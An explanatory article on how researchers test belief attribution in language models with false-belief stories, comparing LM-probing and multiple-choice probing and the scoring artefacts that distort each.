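# LM-probing and multiple-choice probing as measures of belief attribution in language models

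## What is belief attribution, and what are the two ways of testing it?

Belief attribution means saying what someone believes, whether or not the belief is true. It is part of theory of mind, the ability to reason about other people's thoughts, wishes and feelings. Researchers have adapted psychological tests of this ability for language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar systems. They give a model a short story in which one character misses something that happens, and check which belief the model attributes to that character.

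Researchers commonly use two methods to read the model's answer. LM-probing (LM for "language model") compares the probabilities the model gives to the candidate answers and counts the most probable one as its answer. MC-probing (MC for "multiple choice") lists the candidates in the prompt under letters such as A and B and counts the letter the model picks as its answer. The two methods can give different accuracies for the same model and the same stories, so an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it.

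### The false-belief test

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the false-belief test in 1983 to find out at what age children understand that other people can be wrong. As Keller and Eisenmann explain in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), the child watches a character put an object in one place and then sees the object move to another place while the character is away. The child has to indicate where the character will look. In the best-known version, the Sally–Anne test of 1985, Sally leaves a marble in her basket and Anne puts it in a box. A story with the same structure runs:

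> Mara puts her keys in the drawer and leaves the room. While she is away, Tom moves the keys to the jar. Mara comes back.

Mara did not see the move, so she still believes that the keys are in the drawer. This makes it a false-belief story. Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, distinguish several questions that an examiner can ask about such a story. Applied to Mara and her keys, they are:

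| Question | Wording | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief (first-order) | Where will Mara look for her keys? | drawer |
| Reality | Where are the keys? | jar |
| Memory | Where were the keys at the beginning? | drawer |
| Belief (second-order) | Where does Tom think Mara will look for her keys? | drawer |

The reality and memory questions check whether the model followed the story. A model that answers "jar" to the belief question may not have accounted for Mara's absence, or it may have lost track of the story altogether, and its other answers help show which. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes the usual inference that someone who correctly says where the object is, and also says that Sally will look in the old place, can attribute a false belief to her.

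A first-order belief is a belief about the world, such as Mara's belief about her keys. A second-order belief is a belief about another person's belief. In the story above, both questions have the same answer because Tom knows that Mara was out of the room. The answers differ if Mara watches through a window without Tom noticing, because she will then look in the jar while Tom expects her to look in the drawer.

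The keys story is an "unexpected transfer" test. Another version is the "unexpected contents" test, in which a character finds a closed bag labeled "chocolate" that has popcorn inside, and the question is what she thinks the bag contains.

### The true-belief control

In the keys story, the right answer to the belief question is the first location that the text mentions. A model could answer every story of this kind correctly by always naming the first location, without any regard to who saw what. To rule this out, researchers add a true-belief control, which is the same story altered so that the character knows of the change:

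> Mara puts her keys in the drawer. Tom moves the keys to the jar in front of her. Mara leaves the room. Mara comes back.

The control story has the same people, places and move, and it still mentions the drawer before the jar. Mara now knows where her keys are, so the right answer to the belief question is "jar". A model that always names the first location gets every false-belief story right and every control wrong, so it scores 50% on a set with equal numbers of each. Always naming the last location also scores 50%, and so does guessing. A model can do better only if its answers depend on something that differs between the two versions. This could still be a superficial cue, such as the order of the sentences about leaving and moving, so the control removes one shortcut but not all of them.

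Shapira and colleagues point out that Michal Kosinski's 2023 study, which claimed that theory of mind had emerged in newer models, used only false-belief stories, without true-belief controls. They wrote true-belief versions of his unexpected-contents stories.

The ToMi dataset (Le et al., 2019) contains both false-belief and true-belief items. A rule-based program generates its stories from randomly chosen characters, objects and containers, two characters and one object per story, and adds irrelevant sentences so that models cannot simply learn the template. In one false-belief item, Nathan leaves the garden before Noah moves a banana from the basket to a suitcase. In one true-belief item, Carter leaves the cellar only after Elizabeth moves the slippers. Every question has two possible answers, the object's original location and its final one.

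Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, used ToMi to test GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. They first filtered the data, because the program had marked some false-belief questions with the answer of an all-knowing observer instead of the character's. They kept 5,170 of the 5,994 stories in the development set and drew 1,861 questions from them. GPT-3 answered 90–100% of the factual questions correctly once it had seen a few worked examples, but at best 60% of the questions about beliefs.

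That 60% looks even weaker given the mix of questions. Of the 1,342 belief questions, 778 were true-belief and 564 false-belief, so a model that always named the final location would have scored 58%. Sap and colleagues found that GPT-3 tended to choose the most recent location, most strongly when the prompt contained about four worked examples. An overall score can hide the same problem in later models. Shapira and colleagues report that GPT-3.5, a successor of GPT-3, scored 70% on a sample of ToMi but only 46% on the false-belief questions, slightly below chance.

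### What a language model outputs

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text such as words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "unhappiness", which one common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". Given any text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce a reply, the software picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called "temperature" controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token.

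Suppose that after the keys story and "Mara thinks the keys are in the", a model gives "drawer" a probability of 0.30 and "jar" 0.15. The remaining 0.55 is spread over other continuations, such as "kitchen" or "car". Researchers usually work with the logarithm of a probability, called the log-probability, which is about −1.20 for "drawer" and −1.90 for "jar". Log-probabilities are never positive, since no probability exceeds 1, and the more probable answer has the value closer to zero. The difference between the two, 0.69, is the log-odds of "drawer" against "jar", which corresponds to a probability ratio of two to one.

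Logarithms are also convenient for answers of more than one token. The probability of "kitchen drawer" is the probability of "kitchen" multiplied by the probability of "drawer" given "kitchen". If these are 0.2 and 0.5, the product is 0.1. Adding their logarithms, −1.61 and −0.69, gives −2.30, which is the logarithm of 0.1.

Models also differ in their training. A base model has learned only to predict the next token, from very large amounts of text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that its developers have trained further on examples of instructions and suitable responses. Many developers add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's outputs and further training makes the kinds of output they prefer more likely. Developers also train some recent models to write out a chain of reasoning before answering.

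All of these models still compute a probability for each possible next token, but they differ in which tokens they make probable. A base model tends to continue a text the way similar texts continue, so it may follow a question with an answer, or with another question, as on an exam sheet. An instruction-tuned model is much more likely to treat the question as a request and reply to it.

### One item in two forms

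In LM-probing form, the model receives the keys story and then an unfinished sentence:

> Mara thinks the keys are in the ...

The researcher compares the probabilities the model assigns to "drawer" and "jar" as continuations. With the figures above, the model's answer is "drawer", which is correct. The prompt does not present the two words as answer options, and the model does not have to write anything. The 0.55 probability assigned to other words does not affect the result.

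In MC-probing form, the model receives the same story followed by a question and labelled options:

> Where does Mara think the keys are?
> A. the drawer
> B. the jar
> Answer with A or B.

In multiple-choice probing, the model's answer is the letter it writes. That answer still depends on next-token probabilities, but on those of "A" and "B" instead of "drawer" and "jar". Where the probabilities are available, a researcher can also compare those of the letters directly. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026), a study of ways to test base models, uses this comparison in its "multiple-choice formulation".

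LM-probing often uses unfinished sentences but doesn't require them. Sap and colleagues kept ToMi's questions as questions and scored each location as the text that would follow. In some experiments, Shapira and colleagues used MC-probing on unfinished sentences. They also rewrote part of ToMi into this form, so that "Where will Chloe look for the boots?" became "Chloe will look for the boots in the". Wording and scoring method are therefore separate choices, and researchers who change both at once cannot tell which change affected the score.

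### Where the names come from

Both practices were in use before they were named. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes tasks with several possible completions and compares the likelihood that the model gives to each. Sap and colleagues followed this procedure in 2022 and called it language probing.

In March 2023 Sap and colleagues added an appendix on OpenAI's newer models. Their original method needed the model's scores for a given piece of text, which the interfaces for GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 no longer returned. They therefore added a second method, which listed the two or three candidate answers under letters and asked the model for a letter. They named the original method "LM probing" and the new one "MC probing". They could use both methods on GPT-3 and two of its instruction-tuned successors, but only MC probing on GPT-3.5-Turbo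 and GPT-4.

*Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, which Sap co-authored, followed as a preprint on 24 May 2023 and appeared at the EACL conference in March 2024. It defines both methods in one passage, along with a third, CoT-probing (for "chain of thought"), which asks the model to reason step by step in writing before it gives a final answer. The passage loosely describes GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as models that do not produce probabilities. Both models compute probabilities, but OpenAI's interface withheld them.

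These names are not standard outside this line of work, and "multiple choice" is especially misleading. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* uses the phrase for tasks that it scores by LM-probing. So does *Improving Instruct Models for Free* (2025), which calls the variant with visible options "fast multiple choice". *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, calls LM-probing the "completion/cloze formulation". Readers can reliably identify a paper's method by checking whether the model saw the options and whether the score is for the answer's text or its label.

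### Other meanings of "belief" and "probing"

The belief a model attributes to Mara is distinct from what the model itself treats as true. In the keys story, the belief question tests the first and the reality question tests the second. A model that answers "jar" to both is right about where the keys are but wrong about where Mara thinks they are. GPT-3 showed a large gap between the two on ToMi, answering almost perfectly about where objects were but poorly about where characters thought they were. A false-belief test does not show whether a model has beliefs of its own about the world.

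Hu and colleagues separate two questions that researchers often conflate: whether a model's answers about mental states match people's answers, and whether the model reaches them by the same kind of computation. LM-probing and MC-probing both measure answers, so saying that a model "attributes" a belief to Mara in this sense describes its output and leaves open how the model produced it.

"Probing" also has an older, quite different meaning in neural network research, where it refers to training a small classifier on a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) to see whether some piece of information can be recovered from them. Hu and colleagues mention a 2023 study in which Jamali and colleagues reported that these activations carry information about true and false beliefs. Such a finding concerns information present inside the model, which the model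 might not use when it answers. LM-probing needs only the model's output probabilities, and MC-probing can be done with only the text of its reply, so neither requires a classifier or access to activations.

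## How does LM-probing produce an answer, and what distorts it?

LM-probing compares the probabilities a model assigns to two candidate words and takes the more probable word as the answer. Those probabilities depend on what the character in the story knows, but also on how common each word is, how many tokens it has, which location the story mentions first and whether the final sentence contains the verb "thinks". When the two probabilities are close, any of these factors can change the answer.

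### From probabilities to an answer

The two candidate answers are the start location, where the character left the object, and the end location, where it is now. After the story and the unfinished sentence, the researcher reads off the probability of each, adding up log-probabilities if a location has several tokens. The two results then go into a single number, the log-odds of the start location against the end location:

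> log-odds = log₂ [ P(start location) / P(end location) ]

Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, use this formula with base-2 logarithms, so that each unit stands for a doubling. At +1 the start location is twice as probable as the end location, at +2 four times, and at −1 half as probable. (The earlier value of 0.69 for a ratio of two to one is in natural logarithms.)

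A positive value means the model's answer is the start location, and a negative value means it is the end location. Rivière and colleagues also treat a value of exactly zero as an answer for the end location. The correct answer is the start location for a false-belief story and the end location for a true-belief control. Accuracy is the share of items answered correctly under this rule.

### Accuracy and sensitivity to knowledge state

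The rule uses only the sign of the log-odds, not their size. Suppose a model gives the following probabilities for Mara's keys. The neutral text is the final sentence without the story.

| Text | P(drawer) | P(jar) | Log-odds | Model's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-belief story | 0.30 | 0.10 | +1.58 | drawer | drawer |
| True-belief control | 0.24 | 0.20 | +0.26 | drawer | jar |
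| Neutral text | 0.08 | 0.04 | +1.00 | | |

The model answers "drawer" both times and scores 50%, the same as a model that ignores who saw what. But its probabilities change in the right direction. When Mara watches the move, the odds in favour of "drawer" fall from 3:1 to 1.2:1. The difference between the two log-odds, 1.32, is the model's sensitivity to knowledge state.

Accuracy doesn't reflect this change because the model gives "drawer" a higher probability even without any text about Mara. This preference, measured on the neutral text, is +1. Subtracting it from both log-odds leaves +0.58 for the false-belief story and −0.74 for the control, which makes both answers correct. The sensitivity is still 1.32 because the same amount was subtracted from both values.

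A model can also have high accuracy and low sensitivity. If its log-odds are +0.10 for the story and −0.10 for the control, its accuracy is 100% because the two values fall on opposite sides of zero, but its sensitivity, which is the distance between them, is only 0.20. Sensitivity is better for detecting whether the character's knowledge affects the model's predictions at all. But it is a poor measure of how often the model's preferred answer is right, which is what someone who relies on those answers needs to know.

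### A balanced set of stories

A single pair of stories cannot separate the effect of knowledge from the effects of word choice and order. Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, therefore wrote 12 scenarios in 16 versions each, 192 passages in all. The versions combine two settings of four features:

- whether the main character sees the object move
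- whether the passage mentions the start or the end location first
- whether it mentions the start or the end location last
- whether the final sentence says that the character "thinks" the object is somewhere or "goes to get" it from somewhere.

The story about Mara's keys doesn't work in this design as written, because it always mentions the drawer first. Trott and colleagues solved this by adding a second object. In one passage, Sean puts a book in a box and picks up a sweater from a basket, and Anna later moves the book from the box to the basket. The writer can mention the book or the sweater first without changing what happens. Anna can likewise move the book "from the box to the basket" or "to the basket from the box", and every version mentions each location twice.

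Trott and colleagues tested text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3. It chose the right location for 74.5% of the passages. To measure sensitivity, they fitted a regression, a statistical model that estimates how far each of the four features shifts the log-odds, and allowed for differences between scenarios. Including the character's knowledge clearly improved the fit (χ² = 18.6, p < .001). The log-odds of the start location were lower, as they should be, when the character had seen the move.

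Human readers completed the same passages with a word of their own, one passage per person, and 82.7% of their answers were right. That figure excludes 513 of the 1,156 participants, who failed at least one question about where the object really was at the start or end. With them included, and counting only answers that named one of the two locations, human accuracy was 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's. Trott and colleagues consider the filtered figure a better estimate of what attentive readers do. This is plausible, since most of the wrong answers to the check questions named neither location. GPT-3 answered both check questions correctly for 86% of the passages.

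Rivière and colleagues have since used the passages, as have *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) and *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026). Trott, Taylor and colleagues report accuracy and sensitivity separately for 41 open-weight models (models whose developers have released the trained network for others to run).

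### Different wordings of the same answer

LM-probing scores a particular string, and several strings can express the same answer. Suppose a model gives "jar" a probability of 0.22, "drawer" 0.18, and "desk drawer" and "top drawer" a combined 0.14. The model then gives a total probability of 0.32 to Mara looking in the drawer, more than it gives to the jar, but a researcher who scores only "drawer" and "jar" will record "jar" as the model's answer.

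*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this problem. Its main example is a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with "whirlpool bath" as the only sensible option on the list. A language model can give most of its probability to "bathtub", which is also a good answer but is not on the list, leaving little for "whirlpool bath". In another example, a question about the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada", but replacing "USA" with "U.S. of A.", a much rarer string with the same meaning, reversed the ranking.

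False-belief stories are less exposed to this problem than general-knowledge questions, because the story names the two locations and a model tends to reuse those words. Trott and colleagues tested GPT-3 on 192 passages. Its most probable next word was correct for 73.4% of them when any word was allowed, and for 74.5% when they compared only the two locations, a difference of two passages. So when the right location was more probable than the wrong one, another word was rarely more probable than both. This check cannot detect cases where the wrong location wins because the right one's probability is split among several wordings.

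Showing the model the permitted answers can reduce the competition. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) reports that listing the options in the prompt, together with one worked example that also lists them, brings the total probability on those options close to 100% in every model tested, but does not always improve accuracy. Listing the options also makes LM-probing more like MC-probing.

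### Answer length

For an answer *a* made up of *n* tokens, t₁ to tₙ, the raw score is the sum of the log-probabilities, each conditional on the story and the tokens before it:

> raw score = log P(t₁ | story) + log P(t₂ | story, t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | story, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

Each further token lowers this score or at best leaves it unchanged, so a long answer tends to lose to a short one. Length averaging compensates by dividing by the number of tokens:

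> length-averaged score = raw score / n

The two scores can rank the same answers differently. Suppose the candidates after some version of the keys story are "jar", with a probability of 0.15, and "kitchen drawer", whose tokens have probabilities of 0.20 and 0.50.

| Answer | Probability | Raw score (log₂) | Tokens | Length-averaged score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jar | 0.15 | −2.74 | 1 | −2.74 |
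| kitchen drawer | 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10 | −3.32 | 2 | −1.66 |

The raw score selects "jar" and the averaged score selects "kitchen drawer", although nothing about the model or the story has changed.

Averaging removes the automatic penalty for length, but it treats every token as equal evidence for the answer. The later tokens of a fixed expression are often nearly certain once the first one is there, so they pull up the average. If "filing" has a probability of 0.02 and "cabinet" follows it with a probability of 0.95, the whole answer has a probability of 0.019 and an averaged score of −2.86. That beats "jar", which scores −3.32, even though "jar" has a probability of 0.10, about five times as high.

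Scores can also be distorted because a token such as "cup" can be a whole answer or the beginning of "cupboard". If a model gives "cup" a probability of 0.20 but continues it with "board" 60% of the time, the word "cup" has a probability of only 0.08. Kouwenhoven and colleagues correct for this with a method that Tiago Pimentel and Clara Meister published in 2024. The method multiplies the probability of the answer's tokens by the probability that a new word begins after them, then divides by the probability that a new word begins where the answer starts. This requires the model's probabilities for its entire vocabulary, so it is practical mainly for models that researchers can run themselves. Trott and colleagues summed the token log-probabilities without correcting for length or word endings.

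### Word frequency and prior correction

A model may favour "drawer" over "jar" simply because keys are more often in drawers in the text it learned from. Prior correction divides the probability of an answer after the story by its probability after a neutral text, or equivalently subtracts one logarithm from the other:

> prior-corrected score = log P(answer | story) − log P(answer | neutral text)

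In the earlier example, the false-belief story raises the probability of "drawer" from 0.08 to 0.30, a factor of 3.75, and that of "jar" from 0.04 to 0.10, a factor of 2.5, so the corrected answer is "drawer". The control raises the probability of "drawer" by a factor of 3 and that of "jar" by a factor of 5, so the corrected answer is "jar".

Holtzman and colleagues proposed this form of the correction and called it "domain conditional pointwise mutual information". They found that a model's estimates varied widely when no text came before the answer, so they used a short text that fits the task, usually the end of the prompt. For questions about causes, the neutral text was the word "because". They compared the scores on 16 sets of questions with models from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 families. The table gives the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model on four of these sets, in per cent.

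| Dataset | Raw | Length-averaged | Prior-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| HellaSwag (continuations of a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |

Prior correction was the best score or tied for best on 62.5% of the datasets with this model, and on a larger share with most of the smaller models. It failed where an answer's probability without the question helped identify the right answer. Many of the wrong endings in HellaSwag are odd even without the context, so removing the preference for natural text also removes a good clue. In ARC Easy, the right answers are often stock phrases, and the raw score did best. The table shows how much the choice of score can matter, but none of these datasets tests false beliefs, so it gives no reason to expect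 the same ranking for stories like Mara's.

Holtzman and colleagues also tried to show that competition between wordings was the main reason the raw score did worse. COPA asks, for example, whether a bar closed because it was crowded or because it was 3 AM. They reversed such items, giving the model "It was crowded so" or "It was 3 AM so" and comparing the probability of "the bar closed" after each. The scored text is the same for both options, so neither its wording nor its length can favour one of them. "3 AM" and "3:30AM" scored about −16 and −20 in the original form, but both led to a score of about −12 in the reversed form.

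The totals are less convincing than this example. Reversing the items raised the raw score's accuracy for four of the eight models, left it unchanged for one and lowered it for three, including the two largest. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the original sentences are more natural, which may have offset the gain. The results are consistent with surface-form competition causing some errors, but they don't show that it is the main cause.

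The reversed items help explain why sensitivity is more robust than accuracy. Sensitivity compares the same word, such as "drawer", after the false-belief story and after the control. If a preference for that word or a length penalty has the same effect on the log-odds in both versions, it cancels out.

Prior correction works as intended on false-belief stories only if mentioning the two locations raises the probability of both words by a similar factor. Any story that names a location makes that word more probable, whatever the characters believe, but the probability of a rare word can rise by a much larger factor than that of a common one. Suppose the end location is an urn, and "urn" has a probability of 0.0005 after the neutral text and 0.05 after the false-belief story. Its probability has risen by a factor of 100 and that of "drawer" by only 3.75, so the corrected answer is "urn", although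 "drawer" is six times as probable after the story. Here the correction has replaced a preference for common words with a preference for rare ones.

The effect of a correction also varies from model to model. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared raw, length-averaged and prior-corrected scores, among others, on the same questions about irony, metaphor and other non-literal language. The results changed with the score, and no method was clearly best for all four models. Tsvilodub and colleagues warn that this lets researchers report whichever result they prefer, even without meaning to mislead, and recommend choosing the analysis in advance.

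### Which location comes first

Trott and colleagues found that the log-odds of the start location were 1.32 higher (standard error 0.27) when the passage mentioned that location first, while the most recent mention had no significant effect. On ToMi, by contrast, GPT-3 preferred the most recent location. Trott and colleagues used a later version of the model, different stories and no worked examples. Because GPT-3's position preference differed between the two studies, a researcher can't measure it once and subtract it everywhere.

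Balancing the order prevents such a preference from favouring false-belief stories or controls as a group, but not from causing errors on individual items. Suppose that a model's log-odds would be +1 for a false-belief story and −1 for its control, and that order adds 1.5 when the start location comes first and subtracts 1.5 when it comes second. The false-belief story then gives +2.5 or −0.5, and the control +0.5 or −2.5. Accuracy is 50%, although the average log-odds are still +1 and −1. Averaging over the versions recovers the model's sensitivity of 2 if order has equal and opposite effects in the two arrangements.

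### "Thinks" and "goes to get"

The final sentence can refer to a belief directly, as in "David thinks the wine is in the", or through an action, as in "David goes to get the wine from the". Some papers paraphrase the second wording as "looks for". David will go to where he thinks the wine is, so both sentences have the same right answer. But GPT-3's answers leaned towards the start location after "thinks" and towards the end location after "goes to get". Trott and colleagues found some sensitivity to the character's knowledge with either wording.

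Kouwenhoven and colleagues repeated the test on 17 open-weight models and found the same pattern. The word "thinks" improved accuracy on false-belief stories and reduced it on true-belief controls. The pattern is especially clear in OLMo 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Its training data are public, so they could check that the data did not include the test passages. The table shows accuracy at the end of pretraining, when a model has learned only to predict text. Model sizes are in billions (B) of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

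| Model | False belief, "thinks" | False belief, "goes to get" | True belief, "thinks" | True belief, "goes to get" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 29% | 25% | 75% | 77% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 56% | 4% | 69% | 100% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 94% | 54% | 19% | 90% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 98% | 83% | 35% | 75% |

What the character knew made more difference to the 13B model's answers with "goes to get" than with "thinks", even though the model's false-belief score was much lower with "goes to get". The counts here are calculated from the percentages, with 48 passages in each cell. With "thinks", the model chose the start location for 45 of the false-belief stories, but also for 39 of the controls, where the character saw the move and that answer is wrong. The difference is only 6. With "goes to get", it chose the start location for 26 false-belief stories and 5 controls, a difference of 21. A researcher who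 tested the model only on false-belief stories with "thinks" would report 94% and might conclude that it attributes beliefs almost perfectly.

With "goes to get", the 7B model chose the end location for nearly every passage of either kind, so its perfect score on those controls is no evidence that it followed what the character saw.

Rivière and colleagues compared OLMo 2 with Pythia, an older EleutherAI model family trained on much less text (about 0.3 trillion tokens, against 4 to 5 trillion for OLMo 2). Both families include versions saved at many points during training. Pythia's overall accuracy stayed around chance at every size, and only the 7B and 13B OLMo 2 models improved towards the end of the first stage of pretraining. Averaged over its saved versions, the 13B model got 67.5% of the false-belief stories right with "thinks" and 29.5% with "goes to get". On the controls, it got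 50.3% right with "thinks" and 78.1% with "goes to get".

Late in that stage, the 13B model's accuracy suddenly fell on controls with "thinks" and rose on false-belief stories with "goes to get". A general shift towards answering with the start location would produce both changes, since that location is wrong in the controls and right in the false-belief stories. The rise may therefore not reflect a new ability.

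#### A character who always knows

Rivière and colleagues then changed the final sentence to refer to the character who moves the object. In the wine story, David leaves the wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge. "Marta thinks the wine is in the" should end in "fridge" whether or not David was watching, because Marta put it there. On average, OLMo 2 13B gave the garage the higher probability. The only other model to make this kind of error was the smallest Pythia, with 14 million parameters.

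The error was also more pronounced when David had missed the move, even though the sentence was about Marta. In the regression for this test, changing the wording shifted the log-odds by an estimated 3.19 (roughly a ninefold change in the odds), and changing what David knew shifted them by 1.35. A true-belief control about David would not reveal this confusion between characters.

When the added sentence was about facts, such as "At the end of the story, the shovel was in the", the model was usually right about the object's first and last locations and about who had moved it, so it had not simply lost track of the story. But it was poor at naming the person who had first put the object down, and tended to name the person who moved it later. It made the same errors when Rivière and colleagues rewrote the factual sentences to all use the same verb. Getting the locations right is therefore not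 enough to show that a model has distinguished what each character did and saw.

#### Why the wording matters

One explanation is the way English speakers use "knows" and "thinks". "Knows" implies that what follows is true, while "thinks", a non-factive verb, leaves this open. A speaker who is sure that David is right would normally say that he knows where the wine is, so "thinks" can suggest that he is wrong. Trott, Taylor and colleagues found that human readers also chose the start location more often after "thinks". To that extent the models have learned a real regularity of English, but it leads to the wrong answer in a true-belief control.

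Alternatively, models may have learned the usual script of Sally–Anne stories, in which a sentence about what someone thinks tends to come after an object is moved without that person seeing it. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that both factors play a part. They point out that testing this would require training a model on text without such stories.

Researchers looked for a cause inside OLMo 2 7B Instruct by computing the average difference between its internal activations after "thinks" and after "goes to get". They then added this difference to the activations while the model processed other scenarios, a technique called steering. In the middle layers, adding it to passages with "goes to get" raised accuracy on false-belief stories and lowered it on controls. Subtracting it from passages with "thinks" had the opposite effects. These changes are what one would expect if the difference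 between the sentences drives the answers.

The experiment is evidence that the wording affects the answers, at least in this one model, but it does not show that the word "thinks" alone is responsible, because the two sentences differ in more than the verb. "Goes to get the wine from the" may itself suggest that the wine is there, which would favour the end location. All these studies use the same two sentence patterns, so they cannot show how much of the gap comes from "thinks" shifting answers one way and how much from "goes to get" shifting them the other. Kouwenhoven and colleagues acknowledge that other verbs, such as "believes" and "assumes", still need testing.

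Further training does not reliably remove the effect. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that, across the 17 models, instruction tuning weakened it somewhat, while training for step-by-step reasoning strengthened it. The reasoning models were also scored by LM-probing, so they completed the sentence without first writing out any reasoning.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues also score the models more strictly, counting an answer as correct only if the model is right with both wordings of the same passage. A model that always chooses the start location after "thinks" and the end location after "goes to get" scores zero, instead of the 50% it would get under ordinary accuracy. OLMo 2 13B's strict score on true-belief controls cannot exceed 19%, because it answers only 19% of those with "thinks" correctly. Strict scoring prevents a favorable wording from inflating the result, but it does not distinguish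 a model that misreads the implication of one verb from a model that ignores what the character saw.

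## How does MC-probing produce an answer, and what distorts it?

The answer in MC-probing is a label such as A or B, so the score no longer depends directly on how long or how common the words "drawer" and "jar" are. But the model has to connect each label with the right option. The score can also depend on a preference for one label, the order of the options, clues within them, and whether the model replies with a label at all.

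### From a prompt to a letter

The researcher builds a prompt from the story, the question, the labelled options and usually an instruction on how to format the reply. *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023), a study of prompts for belief questions, asks the model to write "Answer", then the letter of the chosen option, then its text. The researcher can get a letter from the model in two ways.

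In letter extraction, the model writes a reply and a program searches it for the letter of the chosen option. "B", "B. the drawer" and "The answer is B" all count as B. The search rule needs care because it can mistake the word "A" for an option letter. Suppose option A is the jar and option B is the drawer, and the model replies "A drawer is where she left them". A program that takes the first standalone capital A or B will record the jar, even though the model answered the drawer.

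In label scoring, the model doesn't write anything. The researcher compares the probabilities of the labels as the next token after the prompt:

> model's answer = the label with the highest P(label | prompt)

One variant of MC-probing takes the most probable label as the answer, so if "A" has a probability of 0.55 and "B" 0.35, the answer is A. This variant uses probabilities, as LM-probing does, but it is still MC-probing because it scores the labels rather than the texts of the answers. After a story about Mara's keys, the probability of "drawer" is meaningful with or without a list of options, while the probability of "A" is meaningful only because the prompt has paired "A" with the drawer. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) compares the two kinds of scoring on 22 models and calls label scoring "symbol-based" and text scoring "cloze-style".

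*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) used both variants. It scored the labels by their probabilities for 19 open models. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose interface withheld the probabilities, it took the first token the model wrote at temperature zero. The two variants agree at that temperature as long as the reply begins with a label.

Neither variant needs corrections for length or word frequency. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, name two further advantages. The model can compare the options with each other, and label scoring takes only one run of the model per question, while LM-probing takes one run per option, or two per option with prior correction.

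### Connecting an option with its label

To answer correctly, the model has to work out that Mara will look in the drawer and then find the label that belongs to the drawer, an ability Robinson and colleagues named symbol binding. GPT-3 often failed at this. Given the options "Pizza", "Lollipop" and "French beans", it gave the highest probability to "A", the label for the pizza. With the order reversed, it still gave the highest probability to "A", which now stood for the French beans.

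Robinson and colleagues measured symbol binding by presenting each question with its options in every possible order and calculating the share of orders in which the model chose the option it chose most often. A question with four options has 24 orders. A model that always chooses the same content scores 100%, and a model that always answers "A" scores 25%, because each option appears under A in a quarter of the orders. The measure ignores whether the choice is right, so a model that always picks the same wrong option also scores 100%. A question with two options has only two orders, so it scores either 100% or 50%.

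On 100 school-science questions, GPT-2 and the smaller of two InstructGPT models (versions of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions) scored close to 25% on consistency. The larger InstructGPT model and Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained on program code, were highly consistent. GPT-3 itself did about half as well, though worked examples in the prompt helped. Both consistent models started as GPT-3, so their further training probably made the difference. Robinson and colleagues suggest that training on code helps because programs constantly refer to items in a list by name or number. But CodeParrot, a version of GPT-2 trained on code, did no better than GPT-2, so training on code was not enough by itself.

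A model can therefore fail the item about Mara's keys without having trouble attributing a belief to Mara. If it always answers "A" and A is correct in half of the items, it scores 50%, even if it would give "drawer" the higher probability under LM-probing.

#### A test of binding alone

In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) isolated binding by using questions that contain their own answer, such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", followed by four labelled colours. Every model they tested was right every time when it could write the colour itself, so any errors in the labelled version must come from the format.

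They moved the right answer through all four positions and used three sets of labels: A to D, the digits 1 to 4, and the unusual letters Q, Z, R and X. Most of the models could handle all three sets. Many were perfect or nearly perfect on the colours but did much worse on questions that needed knowledge or judgement, so weak binding no longer explained their errors. The models were small, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and came from the Olmo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. In 2022 Robinson and colleagues had found weak binding in Jurassic-1 Jumbo, which has 178 billion parameters. The two studies used different tests, but together they suggest that training has made binding much less of a problem.

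In a false-belief test, the memory and reality questions can help show whether a model can connect labels with locations, if they use the same labelled format as the belief question. A model that answers them correctly can evidently make this connection, but one that answers incorrectly may have a problem with the labels or may not have followed the story.

#### How a model selects the label

Wiegreffe and colleagues also looked for the place in the network where the choice of label happens. They used activation patching, which works as follows:

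1. Run the model on a question whose right answer is under A, and check that it answers A.
2. Run it on the same question with the options rearranged, so that the right answer is under B, and store its internal activations.
3. Run the first version again, but replace the activations of one layer, at the last token of the prompt, with the stored ones.
4. Repeat this for each layer and see when the answer changes from A to B.

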